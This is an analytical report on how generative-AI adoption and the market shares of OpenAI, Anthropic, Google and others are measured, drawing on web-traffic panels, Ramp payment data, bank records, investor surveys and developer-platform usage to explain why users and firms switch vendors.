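The OECD team used Similarweb's panel to estimate how many people use chatbots of any brand. It counted monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude websites in 37 countries, counting people who visited more than one site only once. Sensor Tower's total seems to lack this correction. On average, the share of the population using chatbots rose from 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. It rose from 36% to 63% in Singapore and more than doubled in Japan and Turkey. People aged 35 and over made up 38% of visitors in February 2024 and 48% two years later, and ChatGPT's own records also show a shift toward older users.

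From February 2025 to January 2026, while chatbot use was growing this fast, ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by 12 points.

The OECD figures are lower than those from surveys. Eurostat's 2025 survey found that just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, while the OECD estimate for the last quarter of that year was 27%. Most of the difference arises because Eurostat counts anyone who used generative AI once in three months, leaves out children and the very old, and includes uses such as AI summaries in search results, whereas the OECD figure is a monthly average for the whole population. The two sources rank countries in broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.63. The main weakness of the OECD measure is that it covers only websites. Anyone who switches from the ChatGPT site to the phone app is no longer counted, so if people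 are moving to apps, chatbot use has grown faster than the rise from 18% to 28% suggests.

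## Payment records: vendors' shares among businesses

Web traffic is a poor guide to business use, because a company can send Claude a million requests through the API without opening the Claude website. It will still be billed for them. The most widely quoted index of such bills comes from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays suppliers' invoices for its customers. By October 2026 its AI Index drew on the spending of more than 85,000 US firms, up from more than 50,000 that spring and 30,000 a year earlier.

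### What counts as adoption

Each month, Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it paid any amount for an AI product or service. Ramp identifies these payments from merchant names and line items on receipts and bills, so it can find an AI subscription within a longer invoice. A $20 subscription counts as much as a million-dollar contract. Read literally, the rule also counts a firm that pays for a year in advance only in the month it pays.

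The index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. It also misses AI features built into other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. This last gap affects Google most, since a firm whose staff use Gemini inside Google's office programs may pay nothing extra for it. According to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, Google's share was 1% to 2% until Ramp got better at spotting payments for Google's API, which raised it to about 4%. In January 2026 it was 4.5%, while Gemini had 23% of chatbot web visits.

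Ramp's customers range from Visa to dentists and churches, and software start-ups make up less than 10% of them. But Ramp acknowledges that its customers are larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than most American firms. It publishes its results by size and industry so that researchers can reweight them.

Reweighting Ramp's data by firm size or industry would still leave its adoption rate well above the Census Bureau's. In September 2026, 50.0% of Ramp's small firms paid for AI, compared with 65.7% of its large ones. (Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) defines small as under 25 employees and large as 100 or more.) So even if every American firm were small, the reweighted figure would be 50%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau's survey found 19.8% that spring. Accommodation and food, the lowest of the seven industries Ramp lists,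 was at 33.0%. Ramp's customers must therefore differ from other firms of the same size and industry, probably because a firm that picks a new finance platform is also quick to buy other new software.

The index is more useful for comparing vendors and following changes than for estimating how many American firms pay for AI. Changes in the index can still be misleading, because the sample has nearly tripled since spring 2025 and the newer customers may differ from the older ones.

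### OpenAI and Anthropic since October 2025

In October 2025, 44.8% of firms paid for some AI, 35.8% paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. A year later, the figures were 56.8%, 40.6% and 44.8%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ara Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, who runs the index. On these figures, Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI's share rose by almost five points.

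Most of that rise probably comes from a change in how Ramp identifies payments to each vendor, which it introduced with the May 2026 data and announced in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. The table lists the results of the two methods separately. Ramp published the revised figures for January and April only as changes from later months, so those four figures are calculated by subtracting the changes from the later figures.

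| Month | Any AI | OpenAI, old method | Anthropic, old method | OpenAI, revised | Anthropic, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 44.8% | 35.8% | 14.3% | – | – |
| January 2026 | 46.8% | 35.9% | 19.5% | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | 32.3% | 34.4% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| May 2026 | – | – | – | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | – | – | 40.6% | 44.8% |

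Under the revised method, OpenAI's share was roughly flat, at 41.1% in January and 40.6% in October. The FRED Blog gives a similar account, in which OpenAI's share kept rising through most of 2025 and then levelled off. The revision barely changed the overall rate. For September 2025, Ramp's current figures imply 43.8%, and those it published at the time imply 43.9%.

The revision also changes the month in which Anthropic took the lead. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Under the revised method, OpenAI was still about a point ahead in April and fell behind in May.

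OpenAI had objected to the April result. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI's large customers don't pay by credit card. The objection was only partly valid, because Ramp also counts invoices, which make up most of its payment volume. But Ramp's revision, meant to better capture large companies' spending, raised OpenAI's April figure by seven points and Anthropic's by four, so Ramp had evidently been missing more of OpenAI's customers than of Anthropic's.

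Log-in records show the change at about the same time. Okta, which manages employee log-ins for more than 20,000 organisations, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users in April. These records do not depend on who pays or how, so it is fairly certain that the reversal happened, though the exact month is uncertain.

The share of firms paying a third vendor, SpaceXAI, rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. SpaceXAI makes Grok, and Ramp used to list it as xAI. Kharazian thinks it could follow Anthropic's path. Anthropic was at a similar point in March 2025, when its share rose 3.6 points in a month to 7%, and it took seven more months to double that. One month of growth is weak evidence, and SpaceXAI's share of spending on tokens was only 2.2% in late October, slightly lower than a month before.

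### Firms that pay both

The two leading vendors' shares add up to more than the share of firms that pay for any AI, because many firms pay both vendors. In October 2026 the two shares were 44.8% and 40.6%, which add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI. The difference means that at least 28.6% of firms paid both. The true share is higher if some firms paid only other vendors, such as Google, but it cannot exceed OpenAI's share of 40.6%.

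The true figure seems to be close to the minimum. According to Ramp's *Business spend signals*, 52% of the firms that paid either company in summer 2026 paid both. Given July's shares of 43.5% and 39.7%, about 28.5% of all firms paid both.

*Anthropic's breakout month*, a February 2026 post by Ramp, puts the share paying both at 16%, up from 8% a year earlier. The 8% is hard to believe, since the same post reports that only 4% of firms paid Anthropic a year earlier, so no more than 4% can have paid both. Unless Ramp used a different base for the earlier figure, the share paying both at least quadrupled in a year.

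The revised shares can also be used to estimate how the two companies' customers changed during 2026. The table shows the minimum overlap between their customers, calculated by assuming that every firm that pays for AI pays at least one of the two.

| Firms that paid | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI but not Anthropic | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| Both | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Anthropic but not OpenAI | 5.7% | 16.2% |
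| Neither | 53.2% | 43.2% |

OpenAI had about as many customers in October as in January, but the number who did not also pay Anthropic had halved. About 39% of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic in January, and about 70% did by October. More firms may have paid only a smaller vendor in January than these estimates assume. The overlap that month would then be a point or two higher, which would not change the pattern.

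Most of Anthropic's new business customers in January had not switched from OpenAI, though some may have. In a February post, Ramp ruled out switching because about 4% of each company's customers cancelled every month. Equal cancellation rates do not rule it out, however, since OpenAI had almost twice as many customers to lose. OpenAI's cancellations in January came to about 1.5% of all firms. Anthropic grew by 2.8 points after losing about 0.7, so it must have signed up around 3.5%. Even if every firm that left OpenAI had gone to Anthropic, they would have made up only a little over two-fifths of Anthropic's new customers.

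Ramp found that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so in January most had added a second vendor. Anthropic also gained from first-time buyers. Axios reported that Anthropic was taking more than 73% of spending by firms new to AI, which fits the growth in firms that pay Anthropic but not OpenAI.

### Pauses in adoption

The overall rate has risen unevenly. In June 2025, Mousicos reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that the index was flattening after ten months of growth. It was flat again that November, at 45%, with small declines in finance and technology. Kharazian attributed this to the fading effect of a large improvement in the models, which had led to a burst of adoption. A month later the index rose 1.6 points, the largest increase since April, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

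The index rose almost 12 points within a year of seeming to peak at 45% in November 2025. Adoption data are uneven, so a few flat months are weak evidence that an S-curve is levelling off. It is just as easy to overestimate growth. When Ramp launched its revised index, it described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%", but its own measure of paying firms had been 50.6% in April. At the past year's pace of about one point a month, the index would not reach 100% until 2030, and growth normally slows well before adoption is universal.

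Industries are also at different stages of adoption. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, the share of businesses paying for AI was 80.0% in August 2026 and 79.9% in September. Over the same month, the share rose 1.9 points to 43.2% in construction and 1.6 points to 49.9% in retail. The overall share can therefore keep rising for some time after the leading industries level off, and the current level in those industries may be roughly the ceiling for paid use.

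### Spending per employee

Counting firms gives the same weight to a bakery with one subscription and a software company that runs coding agents all day. According to Kharazian, the median firm that pays for AI spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026. Firms in the top 10% spent a median of $801 per employee, and firms in the top 1% spent $10,200, or 625 times as much as the median firm.

About 1% of businesses supply 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive through Ramp. A vendor that lost half its customers outside that group would lose only about a tenth of this revenue if those customers were typical spenders. Revenue can also grow quickly while a vendor's share of firms barely changes. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI said its revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July 2026. In July its share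 of firms on Ramp rose by about 0.2 percentage points.

Most of the largest spenders are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, so a bad year for start-up funding could hit many of them at once. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. According to Kharazian, customer support was second at 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

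Figures for the top 1% are based on a few hundred firms and change as late bills arrive. In September 2026, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that these firms' spending had fallen 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee, and warned that the number might change. Roytburg's article presented the drop as one sign of trouble for AI companies. Ramp has since raised the August figure to $8,568, which is higher than the July figure in the original report. The July figure may also have risen, so it is unclear whether spending fell at all.

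### Token prices and cheaper models

Ramp calculates an effective price for tokens by dividing what firms spend on them by the number they use. This price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September. In late October, it was 56 cents for OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The effective price fell in 2026 both because vendors cut their list prices and because customers moved to cheaper models. The most dramatic cut was OpenAI's, which made its GPT-5.6 Luna model 80% cheaper. Moving to cheaper models lowers the average price even if list prices stay the same. A firm that buys a million tokens at $2 and a million at 40 cents pays an average of $1.20 per million. If it moves half of the $2 tokens to the cheaper model, the average falls to 80 cents. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were making mid-priced models, such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's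 Sonnet, the default for their staff. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September.

Claude Fable 5 shows that there is a limit to what firms would pay for a model. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for it, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that a month after its release, the model made up 6% of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Fortune reported that its share of spending was still about 11% after two months. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost half as much and made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens.

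Prices also affect market share. In early September the effective price was 90 cents at Anthropic and 48 cents at OpenAI. If the two had sold equal numbers of tokens, Anthropic would have received 65% of the money spent on them. A vendor that cuts prices can lose share of spending while gaining share of tokens. Ramp publishes both measures. In the week ending 23 October, firms used 37% more tokens than in the same week of September but spent only 9% more.

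Vendors' weekly shares of token spending change a lot. Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% in the last full week of September to 60.5% four weeks later, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Yet in Kharazian's monthly comparison, October token spending grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. The weekly figures come only from firms that use Ramp's tool for tracking tokens, a smaller and more technical group, so a nine-point swing does not establish a trend.

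Firms have been slower to buy open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Ramp's closest measure is the share of AI-buying firms that use model-serving platforms, which sell access to many models, including open-source and Chinese ones. That share rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.4% in August, when these firms made up 3.6% of all firms. The share using open-source models is lower, because the platforms also sell access to closed ones.

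These heavy AI users spread their spending more widely than other firms do, rather than leaving the big vendors to save money. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, they spent a median of $248 per employee in June, about 23 times as much as the typical AI-buying firm. Anthropic supplied 93.2% of them and OpenAI 85.8%. Only 3.6% bought from neither, so 82.6% must have bought from both.

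### Small firms in Chase's bank records

*Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026), by the bank JPMorganChase, uses a far larger sample, made up of payments from the accounts of 4.6 million small firms between 2019 and 2025. The researchers identified more than 500 AI tools, including older marketing software as well as chatbots, but published no shares by vendor.

By the end of 2025, 17.7% of these firms had paid for AI at least once, up from 5.2% in 2023. Ramp's rate that December was 46.6%, even though the bank's measure is looser and would count a firm that paid only once, in 2021. One reason for the gap is that many of the bank's customers are people who work alone. Among firms with employees, 26.1% had paid for AI, compared with 15.3% of those without. Revenue mattered much less than having staff. Firms with employees and less than $250,000 in annual revenue were more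 likely to have paid than one-person businesses with higher revenue.

In 2025, 72% of the small firms that paid for AI bought one service, 18% bought two and 9% bought three or more. Paying several vendors is much more common among Ramp's customers, where about half of AI buyers pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap is probably larger than the difference between these figures, because a small firm with two services may have a chatbot and a marketing tool rather than two chatbots.

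The median small firm's monthly spending on AI fell from about $78 in 2022 to $28 in 2025 because many new customers started at lower prices. Firms that first paid in 2019 began at about $50 a month and were spending about $90 by 2025. Those that first paid in 2024 started at around $20, the price of a basic chatbot subscription, and one year later were spending only $29 a month. The ratio of regular to occasional payers rose from 1.2 in 2023 to about 1.7 in 2025, so a smaller share of paying small firms seems to be just trying AI.

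The bank's data also fit Rogers's description of the earliest adopters, who could afford to take risks. Firms that bought AI in 2019 had to pay for specialised software with few proven uses, while later ones could start with a cheap general-purpose chatbot. But a firm that first bought AI in 2024 has had less time to find uses for it, so it is too early to conclude that late adopters will always spend less.

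### Surveys by investors

Two venture-capital firms publish estimates of how businesses divide their spending among vendors, and each has invested in the vendor with the largest share in its estimates. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in its annual report *2026* (2026) that Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. The report uses traffic data from OpenRouter, a model-serving platform in which Menlo Ventures has also invested. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, by Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), partners at Andreessen Horowitz, found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in OpenAI.

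| Source | Date | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 2025 | Share of API spending | 27% | 40% |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | Large firms using the vendor's models in production | 78% | 44% |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | Share of large firms' spending on models | about 56% | – |
| Menlo Ventures | 2026 | Share of API spending | 31% | 55% |
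| Ramp | Late October 2026 | Share of token spending | 35% | 61% |

Differences in what was measured help explain the contradiction. Anthropic's growth in 2026 cannot explain it, because Menlo already had Anthropic ahead in 2025. Menlo's shares cover only APIs and leave out chatbot subscriptions, where OpenAI is strong. Wang and colleagues surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and excluded start-ups that make coding tools, which use many tokens. Both choices are defensible, but each happens to favour the company its investor had backed.

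Wang and colleagues, who disclosed a stake in OpenAI, checked their results against a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit. About 85% of those companies were OpenAI customers and about 55% were Anthropic customers. This supports their ranking by number of customers at the start of 2026, although the executives they surveyed were not a random sample. Ramp's token data support Menlo's ranking by API spending. The two surveys are compatible because they rank vendors by different measures, and neither justifies a general claim about which vendor leads among businesses.

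Surveys show that companies rarely rely on one vendor. In the a16z survey, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three vendors' model families; less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. Menlo found that open-source models, which are cheaper, had 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. On Ramp, too, usage of cheap models grows much faster than spending on them.

The a16z survey also covers Microsoft, which Ramp's monthly vendor shares leave out. Among the large companies surveyed, Microsoft's Copilot products led in both office chat and coding, and 65% of the companies preferred to buy from an established supplier when they could. In Okta's log-in records, Microsoft 365 had more than twice as many business accounts as Anthropic and over ten times as many monthly users. But people also log in to Microsoft 365 for email and spreadsheets, and the records do not show how many use its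 AI.

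## Experiments, price changes and product launches: why users switch

Payment records and traffic panels show when a vendor's market share changed, but not why. A vendor may release a model, start an advertising campaign and cut its prices in the same month, and the timing alone can't show which of these changed its share. To tell them apart, researchers need to estimate what would have happened otherwise, using random assignment, a comparison group, or an outside event that forces people to choose. Few studies of generative AI have any of these. The most detailed evidence on product launches comes from marketplaces where software developers choose among models.

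### Model launches on OpenRouter and Azure

Developers on the model-serving platform OpenRouter can replace Claude with Gemini by changing a model's name in their code, so switching should be as easy there as anywhere. OpenRouter also publishes how many tokens each model handles per day. Fradkin (*Demand for LLMs*, 2025) collected these figures for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025 and followed three launches, plotting each new model's use beside that of its likely rivals. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025) then added later launches and data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

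| Launch | Marketplace | What happened to other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Azure | The two most popular models lost customers at once |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | OpenRouter | No visible loss, and total use grew |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | OpenRouter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly what the new model gained, and rivals barely changed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | OpenRouter | Use of DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flattened gradually |
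| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | OpenRouter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about what the new model gained, but kept substantial use |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | OpenRouter | No change in the trends of rivals |

Developers took up each new model within weeks. In most cases they either moved from the same vendor's older model or seemed to bring new work. The Azure result fits this pattern, since OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time. *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech's summary of an economics workshop, concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from other vendors' users.

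That conclusion is less secure than the charts make it look, because OpenRouter was growing so fast. Daily use rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens in the three months that Fradkin studied. If a launch cut a rival model's growth from 10% to 5% a week, the rival would have 13% less use after three weeks than it would otherwise have had, yet its line on the chart would still rise. Other events also coincide with launches. Grok Code Fast 1 was free on a popular coding app, so its success reflects a price cut as well as a new product. Fradkin acknowledges that a before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else changed demand at the same time.

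Even if launches take few customers from rivals, vendors' shares can swing widely because new work goes to new models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic peaked at 50% of tokens early in the year, and Google reached just over 40% by midyear. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed that February. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also report frequent turnover among leading vendors in the 2026 journal version of their paper. ChatGPT's website similarly lost share because its traffic stayed flat while the market grew.

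### One model or several

Fradkin also found a mix of models in popular apps, including the coding tools Cline and Roo Code and two apps for chatting with fictional characters. But each app's data combine many users. If half of Cline's users always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini, the app would show a mix even though nobody used both.

Later data suggest that most apps settle on one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses OpenRouter records up to April 2026. In the latest month, only 35.8% of apps used at least two models, and the median app sent all its tokens to one. On Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their usage to one model, which the economists interpret as a sign of experimenting.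 The Azure figures count a firm that used two OpenAI models as using several, even though it had only one vendor. They also leave out anything the firm bought elsewhere.

Consumers show a similar gap between trying a product and relying on it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American AI users, conducted for the company Profound. Zou weighted the answers to match AI users in general and defined a person's main assistant as the one they use for most of their types of task. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

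| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main users per 100 monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68 |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33 |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12 |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21 |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3 |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% | 6 |

The average respondent had used 2.9 of the eight assistants in the survey. Four in five had tried more than one, but only 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. Specialisation was clearest in coding, where 33% of respondents who coded mainly used Claude and 39% mainly used ChatGPT. A small vendor's assistant can therefore do well in one kind of work without becoming most people's main assistant.

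### Retention and price

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens to study user retention. The team, from OpenRouter and the investor Andreessen Horowitz, grouped users by the month they first used a model and counted how many were active later. Most groups shrank quickly. Retention was highest among people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% of whom were still active five months later. The team calls this the "glass slipper" effect and argues that the first model able to do a difficult job keeps the users who needed that job done, while users who arrive later have less reason to stay.

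If losses were steady, keeping 40% of users after five months would mean losing about 17% a month. Ramp's business customers cancelled OpenAI or Anthropic at about 4% a month. The two figures are compatible because Ramp's counts customers leaving a vendor, while OpenRouter's counts users leaving a model, often for the same vendor's next one. The glass slipper effect may also arise simply because the people who try a model in its first weeks are heavier users to begin with.

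Price is more strongly associated with use among sellers of the same model than across different models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open-source model and found about 12% more use for a 10% lower price. The first comparison understates how much people care about price, because expensive models also tend to be better. The second holds quality fixed, but OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers, so customers don't make all of the switches themselves.

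Neither estimate measures how many customers OpenAI would win by cutting its prices while Anthropic kept its own, which is what matters for market share. Closed vendors rarely change the price of an existing model, so economists have had few cases to study. Demirer and colleagues found open-source models about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet in December 2025 open-source models had only a quarter of OpenRouter's usage. This suggests that price alone does not make most customers switch, though the test scores may miss real differences in quality.

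### When users have to choose

The best evidence on switching between vendors comes from model retirements. Vendors regularly shut down old models, and every program that still calls one fails until somebody changes it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved projects off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He matched 3,933 of these changes to models that the vendors had already shut down, and 2,236 of those included the name of the replacement.

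Only 8% of projects moved to another vendor. Another 16% added a second vendor, and about 70% stayed, usually with the successor their vendor recommended. Projects that had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. An estimated 82% made the change after the shutdown date, so many had little time to compare alternatives. In the simplest projects, which were 78% of the total, the median change added only six lines of code. Projects built on a model specially trained (fine-tuned) on their own data needed nearly 700.

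Because the vendor set the retirement date, this comes closer to a natural experiment than a launch does, but it still doesn't show why developers stay. They may stay because they can keep the same account, billing and access key, or because they like the vendor. In 43% of the changes, the record lists an AI coding assistant as co-author, and an assistant asked to replace a retired model's name might well pick the next model in the same family. The sample also favours projects that someone still maintains, and GitHub includes many hobby projects that no company depends on.

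Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. According to a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, cited in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), programmers' output dropped after the ban and recovered only when they found ways around it. They seem to have gone back to ChatGPT rather than to a competitor, but it had few well-known competitors that spring. A ban on one chatbot today would be a much better test of how easily people switch to another.

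### Starting to use AI and choosing a tool

Most field evidence on take-up is about whether people use generative AI at all, rather than which product they choose. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults in 2025, and 40% named a lack of competence as an obstacle to using chatbots. Training was the best predictor of using chatbots to create and learn rather than for amusement. The survey recruited through social media and newspapers, and 69% of respondents were graduates, so it probably understates the obstacles. Someone who lacks the skill or sees no use for AI is unlikely to be won over by a rival brand that works the same way.

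Employers matter too, though people often start using AI without them. Bick and colleagues found much higher use where employers encouraged it, as described earlier. A poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) found that 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, while only 18% said their job provided a chatbot and another 18% weren't sure. Unless most of the unsure did have access, many workers were supplying their own tools. Neither result comes from a randomised experiment, so neither shows how many more people would use AI if their employer offered a licence.

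Randomised experiments have mostly measured what AI does for people who are given it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) mentions one by Noy and Zhang, in which ChatGPT made people substantially more productive at writing, especially those who had been weakest. This is good evidence of what Rogers called relative advantage, but we can learn little from it about adoption, because the participants did not have to find the tool, pay for it or persuade a manager.

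When Microsoft rolled out coding agents in early 2026, engineers could use Anthropic's Claude Code or Copilot CLI, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares each engineer's output in weeks with and without a tool. Engineers completed 24.9% more code changes in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The tools may not explain these differences, because Microsoft did not assign them at random and engineers may turn to an agent in weeks when they have more code to finish. Several engineers said they had moved towards Copilot CLI after a workshop, and one had dropped Claude Code entirely. The workshop may have caused those moves.

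### DeepSeek in early 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. The chatbot was free, anyone could download the model, and the app topped Apple's US download chart within about a week. News coverage was intense, partly because shares in American chip companies fell sharply. The launch therefore combined a strong product, free access and wide publicity.

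The spike faded in the web data, where the combined share of DeepSeek and three other small chatbots was falling by May 2025. By June 2026, 44.5% of the American AI users in Zou's survey had heard of DeepSeek, but only about a fifth of them had used it in the past month, and hardly anyone made it their main assistant. DeepSeek's use held up much better in China and Russia.

Developers behaved differently from consumers. Some groups of DeepSeek users on OpenRouter shrank and then grew again a few months later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users tried alternatives and came back. Developers with occasional projects would produce the same pattern, because the measure counts anyone who returns after a gap.

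Rogers thought personal recommendation was the main driver of diffusion. In Awan and colleagues' survey of 388 chatbot users, mostly from technology forums, DeepSeek stood out for attracting people by word of mouth. But respondents gave this reason afterwards, and nobody has separated the effect of recommendations from that of the news, which reached the same people in the same weeks.

### Gemini from September 2025

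Gemini's share of web visits grew fastest between October 2025 and January 2026. Google had released a popular image editor, nicknamed Nano Banana, at the end of August, and it released Gemini 3, its new flagship model, in November. In India, the telephone company Jio began giving customers a free subscription to Google's paid AI plan at the end of October. Gemini was also built into Android phones and Google's office programs.

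Epoch AI reports that Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30% between August and November 2025, compared with 5% for ChatGPT. In India, Gemini's daily users grew by 15% in November. The Jio offer could explain this growth, but so could the launch of Gemini 3.

Built-in distribution, the most common explanation for Gemini's rise, cannot by itself explain the timing, because Google had already been adding Gemini to its products for well over a year. Defaults would also bring in many casual users and lower the average time spent in the app, but Gemini users averaged about 11 minutes a day in November, up roughly 120% since March, while ChatGPT users averaged 17 minutes, up 6%. This suggests that better products contributed to the rise, though Google's distribution through Android may have helped them spread faster. Researchers could test this by comparing people whose phones came with Gemini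 to similar people whose phones did not, before and after each launch.

### Claude in February and March 2026

Claude's web visits doubled between February and March 2026, around the time of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military access to Claude in February and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a deal on 27 February to replace Anthropic in classified systems. The next day Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775%.

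The same Saturday, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher than the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Sensor Tower). The size of this boycott depends on the normal rate. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would mean about one in 500 deleted it that Saturday. People who delete the app can also keep their accounts and use the website.

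Claude's rise had begun earlier. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026), it ranked 131st among US iPhone apps at the end of January and spent much of February in the top 20. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* reports that Claude was 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and stayed in the top ten afterwards. The dispute can therefore explain Claude's move from sixth in the middle of that week to first more easily than its climb from 131st.

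Download charts also exaggerate such changes, because they rank apps by recent downloads and most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it. The change was smaller on Android, where ChatGPT still led and Claude was fourth in the US, according to EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*. By mid-March ChatGPT was back on top of Apple's chart, 9to5Mac reported.

Claude's web visits stayed high through the summer, even though downloads fell back. Either the boycott brought in people who liked the product and stayed, or most of the growth came from something else. The second explanation is more likely for businesses, because payment records show that the share of firms paying Anthropic had already grown by more than a third between October and January. It is unclear which explanation is right for consumers. Anthropic could help answer this by reporting how many of the accounts opened that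 weekend were still active in the summer, compared with accounts opened a month earlier.

### What makes switching easy

Every chatbot has a text box that accepts ordinary language, so someone who can use one can use another immediately. Quality is also similar for common tasks. Epoch AI found that the most common use was looking up information, reported by 58% of users. In a survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of respondents used two or more chatbots. The researchers infer that switching costs are negligible, but the finding shows only that adding a chatbot is easy. When Zou asked people to rate the cost of switching, Gemini's users gave the lowest rating among users of the major assistants, but it was still 2.9 on a five-point scale, close to the middle.

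Frequent releases give users a reason to consider other models. OpenRouter's records of turnover are strong evidence that releases change the ranking of models, but the evidence that they take customers from other vendors is much weaker, for the reasons given above.

Building an assistant into products people already use gets them to try it, but Zou's survey is fairly good evidence that it does less to make them rely on it. In the survey, 12% of Copilot users and 3% of Meta AI users had made that product their main assistant, compared with 68% of ChatGPT users. Gemini, which is also bundled, did better than Copilot and Meta AI, at 33%.

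Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices have fallen by a factor of about 600 since 2020. Du also found that concentration among vendors fell over three years from 4,558 to 2,086 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which is equivalent to going from about two equal-sized vendors to nearly five. Lower prices may have helped to reduce concentration, but new vendors also cause price cuts, so the two trends don't show which came first. Price can play little part in most consumers' choices, because the basic chatbots are free.

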